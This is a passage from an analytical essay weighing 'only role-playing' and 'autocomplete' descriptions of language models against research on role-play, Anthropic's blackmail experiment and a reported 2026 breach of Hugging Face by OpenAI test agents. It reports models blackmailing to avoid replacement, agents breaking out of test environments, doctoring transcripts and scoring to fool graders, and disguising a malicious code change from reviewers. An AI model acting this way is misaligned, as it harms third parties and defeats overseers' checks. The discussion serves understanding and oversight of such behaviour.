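| Character training, which also teaches the character's worldview and how it describes itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

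The last row involves no historical character. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The claims tested were also different. The rise of 0.28, for instance, is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them.

The fine-tuned models gave the character's identity in 98 per cent of answers to questions about who they were, but they usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking in character. They defended claims that were both true and accepted at the time in 65 per cent of cases, so they weren't simply giving in to every objection.

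In these models, playing a part does seem to be detectably different from adopting its beliefs, though the difference gets much smaller with character training. This matters for ordinary chatbots because the Assistant is a product of extensive training, not a role that a user has just requested. "Only role-playing" therefore fits a chatbot playing Darwin much better than one behaving as it normally does.

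Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. In the fine-tuned models, the historical beliefs had an average score of 0.43, nearly halfway between false and true, perhaps because such beliefs sound plausible. But the probe scores partly agreed with the results of challenging the models, which defended about 7 per cent of statements with fairly low truth scores and about 27 per cent of those with fairly high ones.

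The paper concludes that in shallow role-play, a model is playing a character "it knows it is playing". This goes further than the evidence. The probes show that the model still represents the character's claims as closer to false than to true, but not that it represents itself as pretending.

### What does the model bring to the part?

If there is a player distinct from the part, something about the model's behaviour should stay the same when the part changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, looked for this by having six recent models act out 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each story partway through, gave each main character a detailed profile and let the models continue. At every important decision, they ran the model again without the character's profile, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories.

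They describe the probability of an action a, in a situation h, as the product of two weights:

π(a | c, h) ∝ q_c(a | h) × w_M(a | h)

Here q_c is how strongly the character c calls for the action, and w_M is how readily the model produces it, whichever character it is playing. Suppose the character's weights are 0.6 for crossing a line, 0.3 for pressing on and 0.1 for holding back, and the model's weights for the same actions are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.05. Pressing on is therefore the most likely result, with a probability of 0.12/0.23, or about 52 per cent, even though the character's highest weight is for crossing the line.

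Zhang and colleagues had another model label each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threats, theft or deception. They found that:

- At about three-quarters of decisions, what the model did without the profile was already within the range that the profile supported.
- The profile led to a fitting action that differed from the model's default at only 7 to 18 per cent of decisions, depending on the model.
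- Where the two disagreed, the default was more often the cautious one.

When interviewed during the stories, the models could still accurately describe their characters' knowledge, relationships and values. One character, Isolde, put her own supremacy above any moral restraint and confirmed this in every interview. But she backed down at a moment that called for force, and the model also backed down when it wasn't given her profile.

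The replays tended to stall. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but when each of the six models played her, she neither accepted nor refused. Only 7 of 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. The same language model narrated the consequences of actions in every replay, so some of the stalling may have come from the narrator rather than from the models playing the parts.

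These results support a modest version of the idea that the player is distinct from the part. A model has dispositions that persist across characters, like an actor who is mild in every role. But this makes "only role-playing" a worse excuse. When a profile called for crossing a line, the model crossed it 80 per cent of the time with the profile and 66 per cent of the time without it. In most of these cases, the situation and the model's own dispositions were enough to produce the behaviour without the character's personality.

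A defender of the phrase could fairly object that the model was still in a story, and that its default is just another character, the Assistant. Removing a profile doesn't reveal a player separate from the characters, and under the persona selection model there may be no such player.

### Do stated beliefs predict role-played behaviour?

Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, used the Trust Game to test whether we can learn how a character will behave by asking the model. In this game, one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to send back. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age or openness affect people's choices, and then had the models play 50 characters with various traits.

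The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, where 1 means the model ranked the groups in the order it later acted out, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. When they explained the game and asked how much each group would trust others, the median correlations for the three models were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. Some answers depended heavily on the question. When the question about trust didn't mention the game, Llama 3.1 70B ranked age groups in exactly the reverse of the order it later acted out, but when it was given the rules, the correlation was 0.8. Several traits had only two or three levels, so swapping two groups could change a correlation a lot.

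Reminding the models of their stated beliefs before they played raised the correlation to 0.8 and 1 in the two Llama models but lowered it to about 0 in Gemma 2. In a version with several rounds, the models' forecasts of their own moves mostly got worse the further ahead they went.

These models are old now, and the researchers suggest that models which reason before answering might be more consistent. People also predict their own behaviour imperfectly. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a model's account of a character reliably predicts how the model will play it. The study doesn't show that the character's goals have no influence on the model's behaviour.

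### The blackmail experiment

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair. Many readers thought that the models had simply recognised the plot of a thriller and continued it.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it said the scenario was a test. This counts against the view that it made threats because it thought the scenario was a game, since we would then expect more blackmail when it said it was being tested.

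These statements don't settle the matter. Characters in thrillers also treat what happens to them as real, so a model could write "this is real" as part of playing a character. What a model writes about its reasoning may also be wrong, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly reported that it had carried the one. And a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

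Nobody assigned the statements to the runs at random, which also creates a statistical problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model outputs either "this is real" or "this is a test" in each of 2,000 runs, and falls into a thriller storyline in 1,000 of them. In the thriller runs, it outputs "this is real" 90 per cent of the time and blackmails someone 80 per cent of the time. In the other runs, both figures are 10 per cent. Within each group, the statement has no effect on whether the model blackmails someone.

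| Statement | Runs | Blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is real" | 900 + 100 = 1,000 | 720 + 10 = 730 | 73% |
| "This is a test" | 100 + 900 = 1,000 | 80 + 90 = 170 | 17% |

The gap could be large even if believing that the scenario was real had no effect, because the storyline could have produced both the statement and the blackmail. To find out whether the belief matters, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of whether the scenario is real and see if its behaviour changes, much as Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant".

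### Could the character be the one with a mind?

Most people who say "only role-playing" assume that if the player has no mind, neither does the character. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue almost the reverse.

They imagine two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing Dungeons and Dragons. Roberta plays a ruthless queen, and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the queen will do by thinking about her desire for order at court, which works far better than studying Roberta's brain cells. But he can predict it equally well by thinking about Roberta's mind, including her wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen. This explanation needs only the two players' minds, instead of four minds for the players and their characters, and it also explains what happens when somebody breaks character. So there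 is no reason to think that the queen has a mind of her own.

Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Different copies of a model, or even different models, may produce successive replies in one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues that outside conversations with a user, a post-trained model behaves much like a base model and shows no unified psychology. Attributing beliefs and desires to the character is then the best available way to predict the conversation. According to interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having a mind is a matter of being predictable in this way. If interpretationism is true, the character plausibly has a mind. Keeling and Street don't claim that it is conscious.

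The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees, arguing that the lasting companion that users seem to meet is an illusion, because ten replies might come from ten data centres, with only a transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street answer that the character belongs to the conversation and not to any one computer. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a single character whom several men play in turn. They also distinguish chatbots from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because users can test their predictions about a chatbot against its replies. Two people asked to predict Wilson's behaviour from his supposed feelings would have no reason to agree, because the ball does nothing to correct them.

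Keeling and Street accept that their argument depends on interpretationism, which they don't defend. They also accept that the argument doesn't cover every character. If a user types "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's training may be enough to explain the pirate talk without assuming a pirate's mind. The story experiments raise another difficulty, because the best predictions of what a character would do combined its goals with the model's usual caution. That looks a little like Roberta's personality showing through the queen's, although a tendency towards caution is much less than a second mind.

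Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also take an interpretationist approach to what ChatGPT wants. On this approach, we find out what it wants by asking which desires best predict what it does, rather than by looking at its training objective. A desire to help the user will often predict more of what it does than a desire to guess the next word.

According to Sturgeon and colleagues, David Chalmers's 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to a language model sharpens the distinction between playing a role and realising it. Some roles can't be played without being realised. An actor can play a man dying of thirst without being thirsty, but an actor who plays a pianist and really performs the sonata is playing the piano. Similarly, a model that plays a competent programmer and writes working code is programming. It is less clear whether playing someone who wants something can amount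 to wanting it, and calling a model's behaviour "only role-playing" assumes that it can't.

### How role-play theorists can reply

Shanahan and colleagues can fairly say that many of these objections apply to a cruder view than theirs. They present role-play as a metaphor, point out where it fails and recommend moving between several metaphors. They take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters. They also say that when a role-played act affects the world, the difference between a model acting for itself and merely playing a character who does so starts to look "a little moot".

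Their best argument is that training can explain what a model says about its feelings. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work, Shanahan considers a chatbot that expresses fear or makes threats when a user says it will be shut down. He thinks the simplest explanation is that it is playing an AI under threat, a character that no doubt appears many times in its training data. As with other reports of feelings, the training explains the words so well that they are poor evidence of real fear. Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously change this. Shanahan and colleagues cite experiments in which some forms of it made models express more desire for self-preservation, and they argue that taking such a desire literally is no less problematic after this training than before.

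This is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot is afraid, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has the goal of avoiding shutdown, if having a goal means reliably choosing actions that lead to it. A fearful tone could come from science fiction without affecting what the system does. But if a model with access to a company's email keeps taking steps to prevent its replacement, and changes its method when one fails, the character's goal helps predict what the model will do next. Role-play may explain how the system came to pursue that goal, but it is no reason to expect the system to stop.

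## What did deflationary accounts of the 2026 Hugging Face breach assume?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, whereas the victims in Anthropic's blackmail experiment were fictional. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, each a model in a harness, to work separately on hacking exercises from a collection called ExploitGym. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol,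 a public model. OpenAI also reports that its models used unauthorised channels and entered other companies' systems, and calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Commentators mostly accept these facts but disagree about how to describe them. In August, Ahmed (2026) asked in *‘Going rogue’* whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Three other writers were sure that it was. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?* in July, before the detailed reports came out. Eryk Salvaggio wrote *Models Don't Go Rogue* for Cybernetic Forests in the week the reports appeared, and a column in Mint followed in September.

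Each account combines observations from the records, inferences about the incident, and theories about what models are or when a word such as "intent" applies. New evidence about the incident can overturn the inferences, but it usually doesn't affect the theories.

| | Observed | Inferred | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport | The model output tokens, a harness ran commands, and the agents got into Hugging Face's servers | The agents were after stored solutions, and the plan came from the unpredictability of language models | Producing tokens is all a model does, and its "static architecture" makes malicious intent impossible |
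| Mint | About 700 agents joined the attack | They took the shortest path to passing the evaluation | The agents were "merely optimizing", which leaves no room for ambition or loyalty |
| Cybernetic Forests | Most of the agents were copies of one model, and they left notes for each other | Training for collaboration led to the notes, and the word "perhaps" set off the whole chain of events | Agents are "stochastic parrots" in a flock, and attributing a mind to them is a mistake |

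### A "rational" plan without intent

Newport writes that a language model can't break into anything on its own, because all it does is "generate reasonable next tokens". He is right that no command would run without a harness. But a few paragraphs later, he writes that the model "came up with a quirky (but rational) plan to achieve the provided goal". The plan was to break into a Hugging Face server and get the solutions.

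Newport could answer that he only means a written plan, like a recipe, which nobody thinks has desires. On this reading, the model wrote out some steps and the harness carried them out. Newport says the harness did so "dutifully", but presumably he means this figuratively.

Without the word "plan", the explanation could be that the model output tokens and the harness executed them. That is true, but it is equally true of an agent that did its exercise as instructed, so it doesn't explain why these agents ended up in Hugging Face's systems. Newport could explain that without using "plan" or "rational", but he would have to say that the model chose steps because they seemed likely to lead to a passing score. That describes a system that represents an outcome and picks steps according to whether they will bring it about, which is close to what many people mean by having a goal. Someone who thinks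 goals also require feelings can reject the word "goal", but they would still have to describe the same process to explain what the agents did.

Newport calls malicious intent "a nonsensical notion" for language models, given their static architecture. This argument needs a premise about what intent requires. A model's weights do stay fixed during use, but a person who could no longer form lasting memories could still intend to boil an egg, and could manage longer projects with a notebook. The agents had something like a notebook, because each harness fed earlier steps back to the model. One agent sent its notes to another that had the same exercise and a larger budget, so that the work could continue. Perhaps intent does require weights that change, but Newport doesn't argue for this.

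His position is easier to defend if he is mainly denying malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But this is still a claim about what the agent was trying to do. Fortune's July article also carried the deflationary-sounding heading "The AI didn't know it was hacking", which is a claim about the agent's knowledge. Later evidence counts against that claim. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

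### What were the agents looking for?

In July, Newport and Fortune wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after analysing more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited that way, which was unintended. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by other means. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

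As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

As with Sally's search for her marble, we can't explain what the agents did from the facts alone. We also need to know how they represented the scorer, and they represented it wrongly. A commenter on Newport's blog predicted from this that the agents wouldn't have done much of what they did if they hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check how they got their answers.

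The Mint column's conclusion that the agents were only "finding the shortest path through whatever stood between them and their evaluation" does not easily fit this case, because the shortest path was to submit the flag, and hundreds of agents spent days on much longer ones. Saying instead that they took the shortest path as far as they could tell would bring back something very like a belief.

The column also claims that the agents were "merely optimizing their cumulative token budget" to reach their assigned goal. But they had been told to use only the specified flaw and that they would fail if they used another approach, so breaking into Hugging Face did not serve that goal. The word "cumulative" is also odd, because each agent had its own exercise and budget. If the agents were maximising something across all their runs, they had a common aim, which is much of what the column denies when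 it says they weren't loyal to the collective.

"Optimizing" can also fit almost any choice after the fact. Agents could set up a script to send the others information about the scorer, at the risk of failing their own exercise. One agent built such a script and then deleted it, reasoning that it would help in less than 5 per cent of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20 per cent. Another agent, with a very large budget left, agreed to end its run early for a similar experiment. It had already seen its flag in a way it thought the scorer would penalize, and it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Both agents were optimizing, but we can't explain why they chose differently without saying what each thought its chances were.

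### Can we trust what the agents wrote?

Most of this evidence is text that the agents produced, and Newport's follow-up post, *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, gives two reasons to distrust it. Models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has nothing to do with how they reached an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it claimed to have carried the one while adding two numbers. They also tend to write in the style of science fiction when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems. He thinks it more likely that the model was using familiar tropes to justify its outputs afterwards. The writer Venkatesh Rao agrees that an agent's monologue is not a direct record of its computation, and warns that both the agents and the people interpreting them can tell stories that go beyond the evidence.

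These are good reasons not to take any single line of reasoning at face value. The idea about tropes also fits some of the vocabulary well, since agents asked one another to accept "permadeath" for the good of the collective. It fits the content of the work much less well, because stories about rogue machines don't usually involve days of research into how an exam is marked. The agents also acted on their view of the scorer. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags, for instance, which makes sense only if seeing a flag could count against them. A message that changes what other agents do is part of the cause of the incident, even if an agent's private monologue has no effect on what it does.

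The investigators' method also gives reason for doubt. They had six days and more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. They found that its analyses contained mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, which may have made the agents look more reasonable and better organised than they were. The investigators say only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer. According to The Decoder, METR put the word "motives" in quotation marks when it called for investigations of such incidents.

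Researchers could settle more of this by rerunning the same exercises and telling half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Those agents should submit their flags and stop if the finding about the scorer is right, but the information should make little difference if the agents were acting out a story about rogue AI. The experiment would be hard to run on the main model involved because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

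As it stands, the finding supports the description that the agents were trying to get a passing score and acted on a mistaken belief about the scorer. It is not evidence that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face or felt anything about it.

### One model, 1,200 times

Salvaggio's essay gives a fuller explanation than the other two. He points out that most of the "1,200 agents" were the same model running many times over, though the phrase suggests 1,200 separate minds. Such copies tend to arrive at similar ideas, so a thousand of them can all make the same mistake. He adds that 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed came from a set that no model had solved, and that OpenAI had suggested the models were trained to collaborate. For these reasons, he finds their note-passing interesting but not unexpected.

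Much of this holds up. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible exercises drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and a researcher told them that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases. They also noticed that agents immediately understood very cryptic messages, and suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar problems. An account that treated the agents as unrelated individuals would not lead us to expect such quick understanding.

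But the copies did not all do the same thing. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators removed part of the name), sent around a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for risky experiments, and some volunteers stalled or argued. Salvaggio's account can allow for this, since each copy had its own exercise, budget and messages to respond to. But to explain a particular agent's behaviour, we need to know what it was responding to and what it was trying to get, and we can't learn either from the word "flock".

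Salvaggio also compares the system to a pinball machine, with language as the steel ball. A ball goes wherever the bumper sends it, but when one way of fooling the scorer failed, the agents tried others with the same aim, including altering the target programs, their own transcripts and the scoring process itself. Salvaggio himself describes the agents in purposeful terms, writing that one "recognized" that its task was impossible and that the notes were "meant to be read by other models". Replacing "meant to be read" with "later read" would omit the reason the notes contained requests and replies.

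Salvaggio has a more specific theory of reasoning. He argues that reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers favours words such as "perhaps" and "maybe", which keep the text going until it reaches a rewarded answer. He traces the incident to a note in which a model used "perhaps", and writes of the model's language that "it is the reasoning". The word is in the record, but nobody has shown that it caused what followed, for example by deleting it and running the model again. His claim that the language is the reasoning also conflicts with the experiments on Claude, in which the steps from "spider" to "8" took place without appearing in the text. Newport also wants to deflate the agents' monologues, but he contradicts Salvaggio by suggesting that the text may have nothing to do with the real computation.

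Salvaggio's inference that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms seems too broad. OpenAI describes the safeguards as "reduced". Wijk and colleagues report that the filters against hacking were off for GPT-5.6 Sol but that, as they understand it, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with any request. This matters because Salvaggio's phrase "off leash" suggests that nothing in the models' training should have held them back.

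### Three "civilizations"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel provoked much of this argument. He wrote, in a passage Newport quotes, that "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" arose at OpenAI over three months, each from the remains of the last. He also named individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026). Even the Mint column, which objects to the analogy, calls it "superb" as an explanation for lay readers.

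The records do show agents communicating in three periods. OpenAI's technical report dates the first messages to May. Agents were using another board in late June, and OpenAI erased that board's contents on 6 July. The board used in the Hugging Face attack appeared on 8 July.

The inference that each group grew out of the last is weak. The July agents could not have read the erased messages, and the agent that founded their main board didn't know that others had started a different one five hours earlier. Salvaggio's account, that copies of similar models in similar situations kept having the same idea, explains the repetition better. Training might have carried something over from one period to the next, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

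"Civilization" also implies lasting institutions and a culture. The agents did develop conventions, such as HOLD and VETO messages to stop one another's experiments. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish keys for signing their messages, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice. So the word fits a little, though all this happened over a few days. An explanation loses nothing by leaving out "civilization" and saying that the agents shared a board, divided up the work and agreed on some rules, but it would be incomplete without any reference to what the agents were trying to do.

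Patel also writes of a "conspiracy" that left people unaware of what was happening. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw in which agents wrote about altering their transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description that could have misled a human reviewer.

### Did either side predict it?

The blogger Sean Goedecke (2026) makes a practical case for mentalistic descriptions in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. He argues that treating agents as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as stochastic parrots. His examples are the agents' self-sacrifice, work for the collective, hierarchy of planners and workers, and arguments and refusals. He says someone who thinks of agents as programs needs a new theory for each of these, while thinking of them as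 "broadly human-like" explains them all "out of the box".

Calling the agents "human-like" may explain their behavior too easily. People sometimes make sacrifices for a group and sometimes refuse to, so the description fits the agents that gave up their runs and would have fitted just as well if none of them had. "Merely optimizing" has the same weakness. Goedecke adds in a footnote that anyone who expects parrots trained on human text to act like humans already agrees with him without knowing it. That makes his view hard to refute, because the other side's correct predictions also count as support for it.

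The agents behaved unlike people in at least one respect. They went to great lengths to doctor the record of their actions but didn't try to hide their written reasoning, which a scorer with full access to the transcripts could also have read. A person falsifying records would be unlikely to leave a written plan alongside them. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents did this, but they suggest that the agents may have learned from training that scorers don't look at the reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. On this point, a fact about training is more useful than the comparison with people.

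Goedecke's own examples support a narrower claim. He says that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers". That is true, but Stockfish is not at all human-like. The example shows that it helps to describe a system by its goals, the approach Dennett defended, but not that the system will be loyal, brave or resentful as a person might be.

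He also claims a track record, saying that his side arguably predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while the other side was still mocking the idea of functional agents in April 2025. He admits that the comparison is partly unfair, because someone can underestimate what agents will be able to do without being wrong about how human they are. The 2009 prediction was also too general for events in July 2026 to have proved it wrong.

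The deflationary explanation of the "swarm" was also a hypothesis, and it was wrong about this incident. Newport's follow-up post first described the swarm as a way to manage long prompts, in which one program hands parts of its task to others. Readers pointed out that these agents had been working on separate exercises and had found one another, and he added a correction on 1 September.

The people who came closest to predicting the breach had watched similar systems at work. ExploitGym had reported that agents often succeeded by exploiting a flaw other than the one they were given. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was warned, after early tests, of a possible "breakaway hacking incident", and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. It is useful to predict that these agents will often look for another way in, and someone can do so without deciding whether the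 agents are more like parrots or people.

### Does "rogue" hide the company's part?

Critics of the mentalistic accounts also object on moral grounds. Salvaggio thinks that talk of rogue models blames "a system from nowhere" and hides the people who built it, set it impossible tasks and failed to monitor it. According to VUB, her university in Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms says in De Tijd that OpenAI itself encouraged the idea that its models had "gone rogue", as if it had given birth to a superpower. Newport wants regulators to hold companies strictly liable for what such systems do.

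Goedecke finds the objection puzzling. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, he writes, nobody would need to show that the interns were "stochastic" before blaming OpenAI. An AI company is responsible for what its training runs do, whether or not the agents are human-like.

He is right about the logic. Whether OpenAI took enough care depends on what it knew and did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. People can explain an agent's behavior by its goals and still make this criticism. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos explains that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless trained otherwise, and points out that competition gives companies little incentive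 to add safety controls on their own.

But the intern example also shows why the critics worry. Interns can share the blame, and an employer may try to shift most of it onto them, as banks have done with "rogue traders". Critics fear that readers will treat a "rogue" model in the same way, but neither Salvaggio nor Newport offers evidence that they do. Researchers could test this by giving people two versions of the same report and asking how much they blame the company.

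A company could also use deflationary language as an excuse, by saying that its tool was unpredictable and the breach was a freak malfunction. Newport answers this by arguing that OpenAI knew how unpredictable the tool was. Describing the agents in terms of goals gives a more direct answer. If agents given impossible tasks regularly look for ways to cheat, a company that sets such tasks can foresee roughly what they will try, and has less excuse for not preparing.

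## Should the deflationary description be the default?

Someone could admit that deflationary phrases like "autocomplete" rest on assumptions but argue that people should still use them until somebody shows that a language model wants or believes anything. This default would work like the presumption of innocence. Although many defendants turn out to be guilty, the jury starts by presuming that they are innocent, and the prosecution has to produce the evidence.

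### The case for starting with less

For most of history, only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so it was sensible to assume that whatever produced it had a mind. *LLMorphism* (2026), a paper on how people compare themselves with language models, argues that we now apply this assumption too widely. Some users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, thought it understood them. If people would sense a mind in a chatbot whether or not it had one, their impression is poor evidence that it does.

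Human-sounding output also has known causes. Until a few years ago, almost all text was written by people for people, and models imitate it. Developers make chatbots friendly because users prefer them that way. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes what can happen when reporters forget this. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of women and girls, major outlets reported that xAI was taking action or that Grok had apologised. Reuters had apparently mistaken a post by Grok for a company statement. The post said that xAI was reviewing the matter, but Grok had no way to check whether this was true. xAI's only reply to Reuters was its stock phrase, "legacy media lies". The apology came after a user had asked Grok for a "heartfelt" one.

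A further argument for the deflationary default is that developers know the training objective because they wrote it, whereas anyone who ascribes a desire to a model has to infer that desire. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes with approval a similar argument that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. McDermott complained that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, and said the researcher should instead call it G0034 and see whether anyone can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

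McDermott's advice is sound, but it doesn't favour "autocomplete". The name G0034 can't mislead anybody because it has no content. A programmer who renamed the loop AUTOCOMPLETE would be making a new claim about how it works. Bender and Inie also go further than McDermott when they write that these systems don't make mistakes or answer questions, and these denials need evidence too.

### Advice from the Associated Press

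In September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, told journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The AP advised them to "explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it" and whom it could affect, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*.

The advice is a rule for reporting, and it is a good one even if the factual claim in the sentence before it is false. A reporter who asked what Grok does and who was responsible for its post would not have mistaken the post for a company statement. The same would hold if Grok had a mind, since an employee who writes an apology at a stranger's request isn't speaking for the company either.

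The factual claim covers four verbs that call for different evidence. When researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude, it answered "Sacramento", which is relevant to whether Claude understands questions about state capitals but not to whether it feels anything. The claim isn't new, since earlier guidance reproduced in AP Stylebook's *AI* already stated that these systems "do not have thoughts or feelings". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the May edition added an entry on AI agents, which it describes as designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. But it is hard to explain what such a system did without mentioning what it was trying to achieve.

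Several critics objected to the claim rather than the rule. According to the Russian news report *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic said that a style guide shouldn't draw such confident metaphysical conclusions. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, pointed out that writers can use mental language without meaning it literally, as AP's own review of a *Transformers* film did with the robot Optimus Prime. OpenAI's head of strategic forecasting went further, saying that current systems clearly think and understand. All three work for companies that build such systems, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't refute them.

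Replacing the verbs is also hard. The Russian report suggests that "the system correctly interprets the request" is more neutral than "the system understands the task", but correctly interpreting a request is much of what people mean by understanding it. Columbia Journalism Review's columnist compares the agents that broke into Hugging Face with a child with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation" who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. That description fits agents pursuing a goal better than it fits what she elsewhere calls "autocomplete machines".

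Reporters may need the rule less often than the argument suggests. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really "Know" Anything?* (2026) describes a study of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. The study found that writers rarely pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with verbs such as "knows".

### Chimpanzees and scheming

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with recent work on whether AI systems scheme, that is, covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

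The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could use language. The ape studies began to collapse when he recorded and counted Nim's signs and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". Terrace proposed that Nim had no grammar and had learned that making lots of signs brought food or tickles sooner.

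Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar faults in the research on scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A widely repeated story says that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test for robots. The researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- **Weak controls.** One study found that models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions when instructed to. This can't rule out the dull explanation that models tend to follow instructions.
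- **Loose definitions.** A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although a model might simply have played badly. The paper accepts the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games.
- **Alarming stories.** A model told both to finish its maths problems and to shut down may waver between the two. If it wavered between recommending two desserts, nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

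They don't conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also accept that researchers often can't entirely avoid words for mental states, but they advise establishing what a word requires before using it. "Deception", for instance, requires a model to give false information while internally representing the truth accurately.

This is a strong argument for starting with a simpler explanation, but the simpler explanations it relies on were specific. Terrace's explanation was that Nim wanted oranges. The mundane explanation of the models' wrong answers is that models follow instructions. "Nim was just moving his hands" would have been true whether or not he knew any grammar, and "the model just predicts tokens" is true whether or not it schemes. So the history of ape language research supports starting with a mundane hypothesis that an experiment could refute,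 and experiments usually can't refute the deflationary slogans.

Some of the criticisms also rest on assumptions. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a model can "pretend", because it has no single identity to keep separate from the pretence. Zhang and colleagues later reported story experiments in which models kept some dispositions across characters, so this is at least partly an open question. The complaint about contrived stories applies less well to the Hugging Face breach, which no experimenter scripted. But an account of that breach still needs the counts and controls that Summerfield and colleagues recommend.

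### A neural network made of goats

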